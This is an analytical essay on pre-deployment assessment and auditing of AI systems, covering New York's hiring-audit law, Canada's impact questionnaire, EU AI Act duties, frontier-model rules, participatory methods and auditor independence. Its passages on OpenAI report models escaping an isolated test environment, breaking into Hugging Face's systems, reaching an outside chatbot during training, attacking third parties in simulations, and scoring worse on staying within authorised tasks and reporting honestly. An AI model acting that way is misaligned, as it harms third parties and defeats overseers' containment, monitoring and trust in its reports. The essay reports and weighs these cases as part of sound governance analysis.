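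In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, to check how many followed the law. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The hundreds of employers with no audit to be found did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its score counts for more than any other criterion, or if the employer relies on it alone or lets it overrule other evidence. An employer whose recruiters read the score alongside a résumé can decide that the law does not apply, and need not tell anyone. Someone who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no covered tool or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

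Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. Hiring software in New York may be mostly fair by this measure, but employers with bad results had good reasons to drop the tool, decide that the law did not cover it, or leave the audit unpublished. Suppose 40 employers commission audits and half get bad results. If 18 of the 20 with good results publish them and nobody else does, the public will see 18 good results and none of the 20 bad ones.

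The New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, he called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints and received only two in those two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the department.

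The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a statement from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Candidates have the same trouble, since they cannot complain about software they don't know exists. Enforcement may improve, since the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

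The audits can also be weak. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out some historical data if the summary discloses this. An employer can often rely on an audit that pools data from many of the vendor's customers, although its own applicants may be quite different. Epic's sepsis alert showed how much results can vary between sites. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability and the choice of demographic groups among the law's problems. They work for an auditing firm that sells software for complying with the law, so they have direct experience and a commercial interest.

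New York's experience suggests that a duty to assess achieves little if each employer decides privately whether the duty applies and the regulator waits for complaints. Too few employers published an audit to settle whether a good audit finds bias.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada requires its own federal government to assess systems before release. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to any system that a federal institution uses to make an administrative decision about a person, or a related assessment. Before the system goes into production, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and release the results. The directive took effect in April 2019, and the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the federal police have assessed systems under it, according to Kaye (2024), *How Canada’s Algorithmic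 Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*.

The assessment is a questionnaire that produces a score. An earlier version, described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, the steps to reduce that risk. The department earns risk points for its answers about matters such as the type of decision, the data and how easily it could reverse a mistake. Its percentage of the available risk points puts the system in one of four impact levels, each covering about a quarter of the scale. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the risk score.

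The level determines what the department has to do. Suppose a system for deciding benefit claims scores 55% on risk. That puts it at level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department has answered the mitigation questions well enough, the score falls to about 47% and the system drops to level II, where it may decide without a human. Duties to explain decisions, train staff and plan for failures also depend on the level. Carrying out these duties does not lower the level afterwards, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

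Outside scrutiny comes mainly from peer review, which the directive requires at levels II to IV. The department contacts and selects the reviewers, and at levels II and III it needs to consult only one expert, according to guidance from the Government of Canada (2025). At level IV, which covers the riskiest systems, the directive works much like licensing because the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve the system before it operates.

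For most other systems, the questionnaire is an easy way to make officials think about risk, but it has limited use for finding faults. The Government of Canada tells users of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* that the 80 or so questions take at least 35 minutes. Gathering the answers can take far longer, but the score doesn't measure how carefully anyone looked for faults. A department could test a health-risk score only on how well it predicts costs and still truthfully answer that it had tested the system.

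Researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University counted 303 automated tools in Canadian government agencies in 2024, when departments had published fewer than 20 assessments. Many of those tools don't make decisions about people, so the gap overstates any failure to comply. But here too the agency using a system has some say in whether the rule applies. The immigration department, for example, did not assess Chinook, a tool its officers use to process visa applications in bulk, saying it contained no decision-making algorithm. Immigration lawyers replied that it still influences decisions.

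The government has reviewed the directive several times. Its *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed peer review and the timing of publication among the problems. Publishing late defeats much of the purpose, because outsiders can't influence a design that the department has already finished. Later amendments told departments to publish the peer review, or a plain-language summary of it, before launch. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) also changed the basic duty from "completing and releasing" the assessment to completing, approving and publishing it. This wording took effect in an amended directive in June 2025, so someone must now take responsibility for the answers.

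These changes should improve the process, but published assessments record only what a department expected before launch. To find out whether the process prevents harm, researchers would have to compare those expectations with what later happened to applicants, or compare assessed systems with similar ones that were not assessed.

### The postponed EU rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act classes two broad groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and access to public benefits. The second is AI built into products that already need an outside safety check under EU law, including many medical devices.

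Article 9 requires the developer of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The developer must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must then reduce those risks and revise the analysis as evidence from use comes in. Before sale, it must test the system against measures and thresholds it has set in advance, and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable.

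Setting the threshold in advance stops a developer from lowering it after a bad result, but the developer can still choose the wrong measure, as the makers of the sepsis alert and the health-risk score did. The Act may also make racial bias easier to find. Finding it usually takes data on race, which European data protection law restricts, but the Act lets developers use such data to detect bias under strict conditions. A 2026 amendment extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems.

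Article 27 separately requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. It does not cover a private employer that uses a hiring tool, unless the employer provides public services. The assessment must describe who will be affected, what harm could follow, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer must then notify a national authority of the result.

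Under Article 43, the developer must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system. For nearly all the uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, the developer does this itself. It checks its own documents and quality controls against the Act, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product. Outside certifiers mainly assess biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and products that already need outside certification, such as medical devices. An outside body would therefore usually have examined a sepsis alert sold to a European hospital, but usually not a hiring tool sold to an employer. National authorities can ask for the developer's evidence later.

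A developer can also conclude that its system poses no significant risk, even if the intended use is listed in Annex III. It must document this conclusion before sale, enter the system in an EU database and show its reasoning to an authority on request. Employers in New York have similar discretion but leave no record when they use it, so the EU rule should be easier to enforce.

No one yet knows how well any of this works. The duties for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products, the delay was one year, to 2 August 2028. The reasons given in the regulation are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and procedures for assessing conformity. Without standards, a developer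 would have had to guess how much accuracy or human oversight the law required.

Even after those dates, many systems will be exempt for a while. A developer that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline may keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. A company that sells its hiring tool to one customer in November 2027 could still sell it to others in 2029. This rewards early launches and gives the company a reason to put off improvements, although most software companies update their products too often to benefit for long.

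The postponement also affects lawsuits. Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant can use the breach of a mandatory safety rule to establish a defect only once the rule applies. Claims that the high-risk duties make AI safer, or that they drive companies out of Europe, will remain forecasts until at least 2028.

### Duties to publish and duties to pass

The postponement does not cover the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as loss of human control or help with making weapons. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

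California's main rule is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A fixed computing threshold covers fewer models as developers learn to train equally capable ones with less computing.

At the federal level, companies signed a voluntary White House accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

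| Rule | What the developer has to do | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Assess systemic risks and, under the code, report on each model to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time of release | The developer, using criteria it has set beforehand; the AI Office can investigate | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
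| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The developer | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Set up a safety team and hire an outside auditor | Not yet settled; minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 | None, because the accord is voluntary |

None of these rules requires a developer to pass a test set and marked by someone else. The code comes closest. A company that signs it promises not to release a model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable, and usually to bring in independent evaluators. But the company writes its own criteria, and most of the evidence goes to the AI Office instead of the public. The code also has "limited legal effect", in the words of the 2026 regulation, and following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The European Commission gained the power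 to fine these developers only in August 2026, so there is little enforcement to judge.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if they don't, so a company's own promises can become binding. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the Californian and the European duties, as well as some risks from models the company uses only internally.

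An early dispute showed how much the wording of such promises matters. In February 2026 Fortune reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work alone for long periods, but it admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The group had a basis for its complaint only because OpenAI had published a framework, but a company that fears such complaints can write a vaguer one.

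The White House accord requires the companies to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first nobody can say exactly what the auditors should check. An auditor without a standard can still find faults, but the public can't easily tell what a clean report means.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, of whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported honestly on what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

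The decision is good evidence that an assessment can stop a release even when the developer does the assessing and loses sales as a result. OpenAI released an earlier update to GPT-4o despite testers' misgivings, because no test measured the fault they had partly noticed. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the company had specific tests for the faults and acted on the results. It released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the assessment delayed the product line by weeks but did not end it.

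Outsiders can confirm that the release did not happen, but to judge how strict the bar was, they would need to know the scores, the pass mark and how earlier models did on the same tests. If a model only has to match its predecessor, the bar may be low, since GPT-6 Astra often attacked third parties in UK AISI's simulations. Outsiders also can't see how often OpenAI's reviewers objected to a model and were overruled. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

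OpenAI has since described reviews at earlier stages too, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. The company reviews both the model and its safeguards before each move to a new stage. During research, it relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

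A review before staff start using a model covers internal use, which rules on public release do not. Once staff start using the model, it can gain access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI therefore tests whether the model gets around security restrictions, and replays records of past Codex work to see how it tends to behave. For public release, OpenAI runs more tests and publishes a system card, and for the most capable models it also brings in outside testers.

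These reviews followed a serious failure in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during a test of hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training, Heath reported in August (*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigations of the break-in, so the public does not depend entirely on OpenAI's account.

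On 20 September a model in training found another way out and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before the company stopped it. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its strongest models until 1 October while it looked for the cause. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That excludes the time people take to decide to give the order, which was probably the longer part of the delay in September.

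OpenAI also wants to base these decisions on safety cases, an idea from aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Like licensing, it puts the burden of proof on the developer. A safety case for training a model might argue that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitors would notice if it did, and that staff could stop it in time. A reviewer can challenge each claim separately. The September incident would have undermined the first claim and supported the second.

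OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour nobody has seen before. In aviation and nuclear power, a regulator reads the safety case and can reject it, whereas OpenAI's reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model.

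### The cost of compulsory testing

Some proposals would give that power to a public body. In September 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme before deployment, or pay at least $1 million a day. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI called for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. This is a weaker demand than a public veto, and it would leave many of the details to legislators.

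Opponents object mainly to the cost and the delay. The European Commission estimated the cost for ordinary high-risk systems when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. It expected the developer of a system costing about €170,000 to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification, a total of between 5% and 9% of the price. The organisation using the system would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

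A developer without a quality management system (documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products) would also have to create one. A study for the Commission estimated the cost at €193,000 to €330,000. Spread over 100 customers, this is at most €3,300 each, but a start-up with one customer would spend more on the procedures than it earned from the sale. In response, the 2026 amendment lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality system, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest. All these figures are forecasts, and because of the postponement, nobody can yet compare them with actual costs.

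The clearest cost figure for frontier models comes from OpenAI, whose new safety monitoring adds 20% to the computing it uses during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to develop, that would be $200 million. A small competitor might find this harder to finance, which is one reason to worry that strict rules would protect the largest companies. But the 20% covers monitoring throughout development, so it is not an estimate of the cost of testing before release. Many tests are far cheaper, such as the University of Michigan researchers' check of a sepsis alert, which used records the hospital already had.

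Delay is probably the stronger objection for frontier models, because new versions appear quickly. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If a regulator took 90 days to examine each version, it would still be examining one when the developer finished the next. Customers would wait longer for improvements, including safer behaviour and fixes for known faults.

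A regulator could shorten the delay by examining only large increases in capability, or by letting a limited number of people use the model while testing continues, as Guerreiro and colleagues propose. Both options rely on the developer still being able to withdraw or correct the model. A developer cannot take back published weights, so a 90-day wait is much easier to justify for a model released this way than for one kept on the developer's own computers.

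## Who takes part in the assessment

Most current rules leave the assessment to the developer or to the organisation that deploys the system. People who favour assessment before deployment usually want more parties to take part, because nobody knows enough to assess an opaque system alone. Developers know the design, the training data and the test results. Deployers know the setting, such as how many alarms a hospital's nurses already have to answer. The people a system affects may know of harms that neither has thought of, and outside experts have less reason to understate the risks.

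How much another party adds depends on whether it notices faults that the others miss. Suppose a hiring tool has ten serious faults and the developer finds six. If an employer finds four, the total could be anywhere from six to ten, depending on how many of those four the developer missed. A few job applicants with no technical training could therefore be more useful than a second team of engineers.

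There is some evidence that different groups notice different risks. In a 2024 study by Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 119 news readers, technology developers and content creators wrote scenarios about how generative AI might harm the news. The groups expected partly different harms. But the scenarios were guesses about the future, so the study could not show whose fears were justified.

### Mantelero's case for participation

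In his 2018 draft, Mantelero argued that AI designers should not control development alone, because their technical education may make them less aware of its effects on society. He wanted committees of experts in fields such as law, ethics and social science to advise them. Such a committee might also notice bias that comes from the makeup of the development team, for example if very few of the developers are women.

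Mantelero added that experts sometimes cannot do the analysis without the communities concerned. Consulting those communities helps reveal competing interests and makes the assessment less likely to overlook a group. Where open consultation is difficult, as in predictive policing, he would rely more on the expert committees.

He also warned that decision makers must not use consultation to "evade their responsibilities". Suppose a hospital asks 20 patients about a new sepsis alert and none objects. If the hospital then chooses to turn the alert on and it misses two-thirds of cases, the hospital cannot fairly blame the patients, who had no way to check the alert's accuracy.

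The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which campaigns for civil society groups, goes further in *A framework for AI systems that truly serve the communities they affect*, arguing that nobody can properly identify a system's effects on human rights without consulting the people most affected. The health-risk score is a counterexample, because the patients it scored could not have noticed its racial bias. Consultation is more likely to reveal harms that people can foresee. For example, a woman on maternity leave could probably have told officials that a rule about six months' unemployment would wrongly exclude her.

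### The HUDERIA method, step by step

The Council of Europe has since published a detailed method, called HUDERIA, for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) is non-binding guidance, so governments and companies may use all, parts or none of it.

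One of its examples is a regional employment agency that uses software to rank about 10,000 applicants a year for short-term public contracts. Such an agency would go through four stages:

1. In the *context-based risk analysis*, a team from the agency describes the system's purpose, data and setting, and lists the groups it could affect. For each possible harm, the team estimates how serious it is, how many people it would reach, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely it is. The team then decides whether to go on with the system and how much further assessment it needs.
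2. In the *stakeholder engagement process*, the team works out who is most at risk and who has the least influence over the design. Its members consider how their own backgrounds may limit what they notice. They then set goals for the consultation, choose a method and carry it out.
3. In the *risk and impact assessment*, the team revises its first estimates using what it has learned. It might find, for instance, that disabled applicants would have more trouble than others in recovering from a wrongful rejection.
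4. In the *mitigation plan*, the team decides what to do about each harm. It should avoid a harm if it can, otherwise reduce it, and only then think about restoring or compensating the victims.

The agency should review the assessment whenever the system or its surroundings change.

The first stage includes "zero questions", such as whether an existing process would solve the problem better than AI. These partly address Kaminski's complaint that regulators take the adoption of a technology for granted. But the team can answer them without speaking to any applicants. Applicants do not take part until the second stage, which is optional, and they may contribute to the mitigation plan only where the agency thinks it appropriate.

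Under this order, if the team wrongly concludes in the first stage that the risk is low, the process can end before anyone consults the people who might have corrected the mistake. A short consultation before that decision would reduce the danger with little extra work. The April 2026 edition also omits the detailed questions for choosing whom to consult and how, which it leaves to a later document.

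Outside experts can join the assessment earlier. If a system relies on techniques that nobody has validated for a similar purpose, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2025) recommends extra controls, such as independent expert review or a closely supervised pilot. These controls would suit many opaque systems, but the agency still decides whether its technique is unvalidated.

### What trials of participation have found

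The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, has designed an assessment that gives patients a larger role. The National Health Service (NHS) planned a national database of medical scans that companies and researchers could use to train or test software. Under the institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), a team that wanted the data would first have to assess its own project. The designers reviewed earlier research and interviewed 20 people with a stake in such assessments, according to techUK's *Event round-up*.

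The team would spend three to five hours discussing and writing down what could go wrong and who would suffer. An NHS committee would reject careless answers. Patients and members of the public would then question the project at a workshop modelled on a citizens' jury, while someone from the NHS took notes. The team would revise its assessment in response, and the committee would decide whether to release the data. The NHS would publish the completed assessment.

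Unlike HUDERIA, this scheme makes the consultation compulsory. The committee receives the NHS note-taker's account along with the developer's revised assessment, so it learns of the patients' objections even if the developer plays them down. It can also withhold something the developer needs. The NHS would organise the workshops centrally, which would help the developers who told the institute they struggled to reach enough patients. But such committees tend to concentrate on privacy, and their members would need wider expertise to judge other harms.

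The institute stressed that it had not yet tested the process it had designed, because the database was still only a proposal. The NHS Transformation Directorate later announced a trial with existing collections, such as its database of Covid-19 chest scans. To learn whether the process works, researchers would have to record which harms the patients raised that the developers had missed, and what the developers changed as a result.

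Public bodies elsewhere have completed fundamental rights assessments, the subject of Article 27 of the EU's AI Act. In 2023 researchers from Utrecht University guided 15 Dutch government organisations through a method in which managers, lawyers and technical staff discuss a system. In January 2025 the Catalan data protection authority published a method that Mantelero helped develop, with four worked cases, including a voice assistant for elderly people and software that predicts which students will drop out. Both projects relied mainly on staff and experts.

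These projects show that ordinary organisations can carry out such an assessment, but they are weak evidence that it prevents harm. In the Catalan method, assessors score each risk first without the planned safeguards and then with them. The second score is based on what they expect the safeguards to do, and nobody has yet checked it against what happened to the students or the elderly people. The cost is also hard to state, because most of it is staff time. The three to five hours in the NHS scheme cover only the developer's first exercise, not the workshop, the committee's work or later revisions.

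Companies seem to do less. In 2023, Groves, Peppin and colleagues, who worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, published a study based on interviews with 12 people about public participation at commercial AI laboratories. The interviewees mostly approved of it, but they described it as expensive and patchy, and said companies had no incentive to be open about it. The researchers concluded that participants got no power over decisions and had little lasting effect. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the same obstacles would apply to most companies that are not legally required to consult anyone.

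### Who decides what counts as an impact

A more basic problem is that whoever chooses what an assessment measures decides which harms count. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, a 2021 paper by Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, raises this problem by distinguishing the harms people suffer from the impacts an assessment measures in place of those harms. For example, the actuaries who judged the health-risk score by how well it predicted costs did not measure how ill Black patients were.

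Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law made a similar argument while the Council of Europe was developing HUDERIA. Their *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights* warns that a company could carry out an assessment in bad faith, to justify a system it does not intend to change. An assessment also produces only a document, which does not oblige anyone to act. The organisations wanted a public forum that could question the developer, judge the answers and impose consequences. They also wanted affected communities to help define the impacts and to have a say in whether to deploy the system.

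The NHS committee would be roughly this kind of forum. A legislature can also choose some of the measures itself, as New York City did with its ratios for race and sex. This stops employers from picking a convenient measure, but the audits don't have to cover age or disability, so a tool could pass while treating older applicants badly.

Lawsuits also depend on someone deciding which harms matter. The EU's Product Liability Directive, for example, does not count discrimination as damage. The criticism by Metcalf and colleagues is therefore a poor reason to prefer liability, though it is a good reason to let more people choose the measures.

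### Why companies may comply only on paper

Even a well-chosen set of measures depends on the company's cooperation. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the law professor Andrew Selbst argues that an assessment needs knowledge only the developer has, so any law must leave the developer some discretion. He expects companies to use this discretion to protect their profits and avoid liability. For example, a company lawyer might advise a team to write that it "considered" bias without recording how much bias it found.

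Selbst still supports compulsory assessments because he thinks they have two purposes. One is to make companies reduce harm early, which he expects will be hard to achieve fully in the short term. The other is to give regulators records that help them learn what to require later, which can work even if some companies comply poorly. If 100 companies file assessments and 60 are evasive, the regulator can still learn from the other 40 which tests are practical and what they reveal.

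That reply is persuasive about methods but less so about risks, because the 40 candid companies may be the ones with little to hide. A regulator who relied on their reports would probably underestimate the dangers of hiring software. Selbst also hopes that writing assessments will gradually change what engineers regard as good practice. This is plausible but would take years, and Ramakrishnan's worry about companies avoiding evidence against themselves would still apply in the meantime.

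### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners are a well-documented example of what can happen when a regulator relies on a well-informed party with a stake in the outcome. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor had set off MCAS, software that pushes the plane's nose down if it appears to be pointing too high.

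American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of its safety review to manufacturers, whose employees check designs on its behalf. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX, according to a 2020 report by the US transport department's inspector general.

Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development. The first version could move the plane's horizontal stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, and the final one by 2.5 degrees. The final version could also act at low speed and on the reading of a single sensor. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers did not. They had therefore assessed the danger of a weaker version of the software.

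Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within seconds. In one of its own simulator tests, a pilot took more than ten seconds and considered the result catastrophic. A congressional investigation found that Boeing did not share this test result with the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did safety work for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

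Boeing's engineers wrote MCAS's rules and could read them, so the system was not opaque in Burrell's technical sense. The regulator failed to understand the danger because the right information did not reach the right people. With a learned model, the developer may not understand the system either. The comparison therefore suggests that an AI regulator would depend even more on the developer, and would need the developer to have a duty to report every important change made after a review.

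The 737 MAX crashes do not prove that delegation always fails. No passenger died in an accident on an American airline between February 2009 and April 2018, when manufacturers were doing much of the certification work. But aviation had decades of experience, detailed standards and public accident investigations to support its delegated checks, while developers of frontier models assess themselves with much less of this support. Congress responded to the crashes in 2020 by tightening the FAA's control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf and requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. It kept delegation, presumably because the FAA could not replace the manufacturers' knowledge.

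### How independent outside evaluators are

Outside evaluators can check a developer's work if the developer does not control what they see or publish. METR, which tests frontier models, does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. For its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR could see the model's reasoning and got answers to questions about its training. In exchange, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed this condition, so readers can take it into account, but they cannot know what the report would have contained without it.

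Testers also need enough time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that some of OpenAI's testers had only days to examine new models, compared with months for an earlier one, and that they often tested versions that were not quite final. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the tested versions were basically identical to those it released. That may be true, but Boeing's engineers also had reasons to think their changes to MCAS were minor. An outside evaluator could check whether the versions matched by repeating a sample of the tests on the released model.

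In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that the terms of service of leading AI companies often discouraged independent safety research, and that researchers working without a company's permission risked losing their accounts or being sued. They asked companies to promise not to punish good-faith research. With such a promise, a wider range of people could look for faults, but they would still lack the inside access that helped some of the auditors in the experiments with planted faults.

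The best evidence on how to make auditors independent comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories there. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. In this group, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% and the factories polluted less.

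Because the researchers made several changes at once, nobody can say which mattered most. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of smoke than one of a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, although an evaluator can rerun many tests if the developer keeps the same version available. Even so, the experiment is a reason for concern about the White House accord, under which AI companies hire their own auditors. A regulator could assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, which would cost the companies about as much as hiring their own.

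### Support among experts and the public

In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society for their opinions on 50 possible safety practices, and 51 replied. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, they report that 98% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that laboratories should take "extensive measures to identify, analyze, and evaluate risks" from powerful models before deployment. The same share supported third-party audits.

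All but one of the 51 people who replied (98%) agreed with the statement about risk assessment. But the researchers had chosen whom to invite, and people who care about safety may have been more likely to answer. The statement also did not mention cost, delay or who should decide whether a risk is acceptable, so people who favour licensing and people who want companies to regulate themselves could both agree with it.

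Polls from 2025 found similar views among the public. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American technology think tank, surveyed 3,128 US adults in April and May. 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. 72% thought that independent experts should test AI systems for safety. The first question is more informative than most because it included a trade-off, although it did not specify how long the delay would be or which benefits people might lose.

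In a UK survey of 3,513 people, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in March 2025, 88% considered it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. A regulator could also use such a power after people had begun to use the product, so this is not quite support for assessment before deployment.

Consultations are weaker evidence than polls because people choose whether to respond. When the Council of Europe asked for views on AI rules, 81% of respondents favoured human rights impact assessments, according to Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). Civil society groups sent 31% of the responses, more than any other sector, after ECNL had encouraged them to take part.

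All these figures measure support for assessment, not how well it works. They suggest that voters would accept compulsory testing, which matters to a legislature, but people can want independent experts to test AI without knowing how many faults the experts would find. In 2023, even the specialists had little evidence of how well assessment worked. Marks and colleagues published their test of whether auditors could uncover a hidden objective about two years later.
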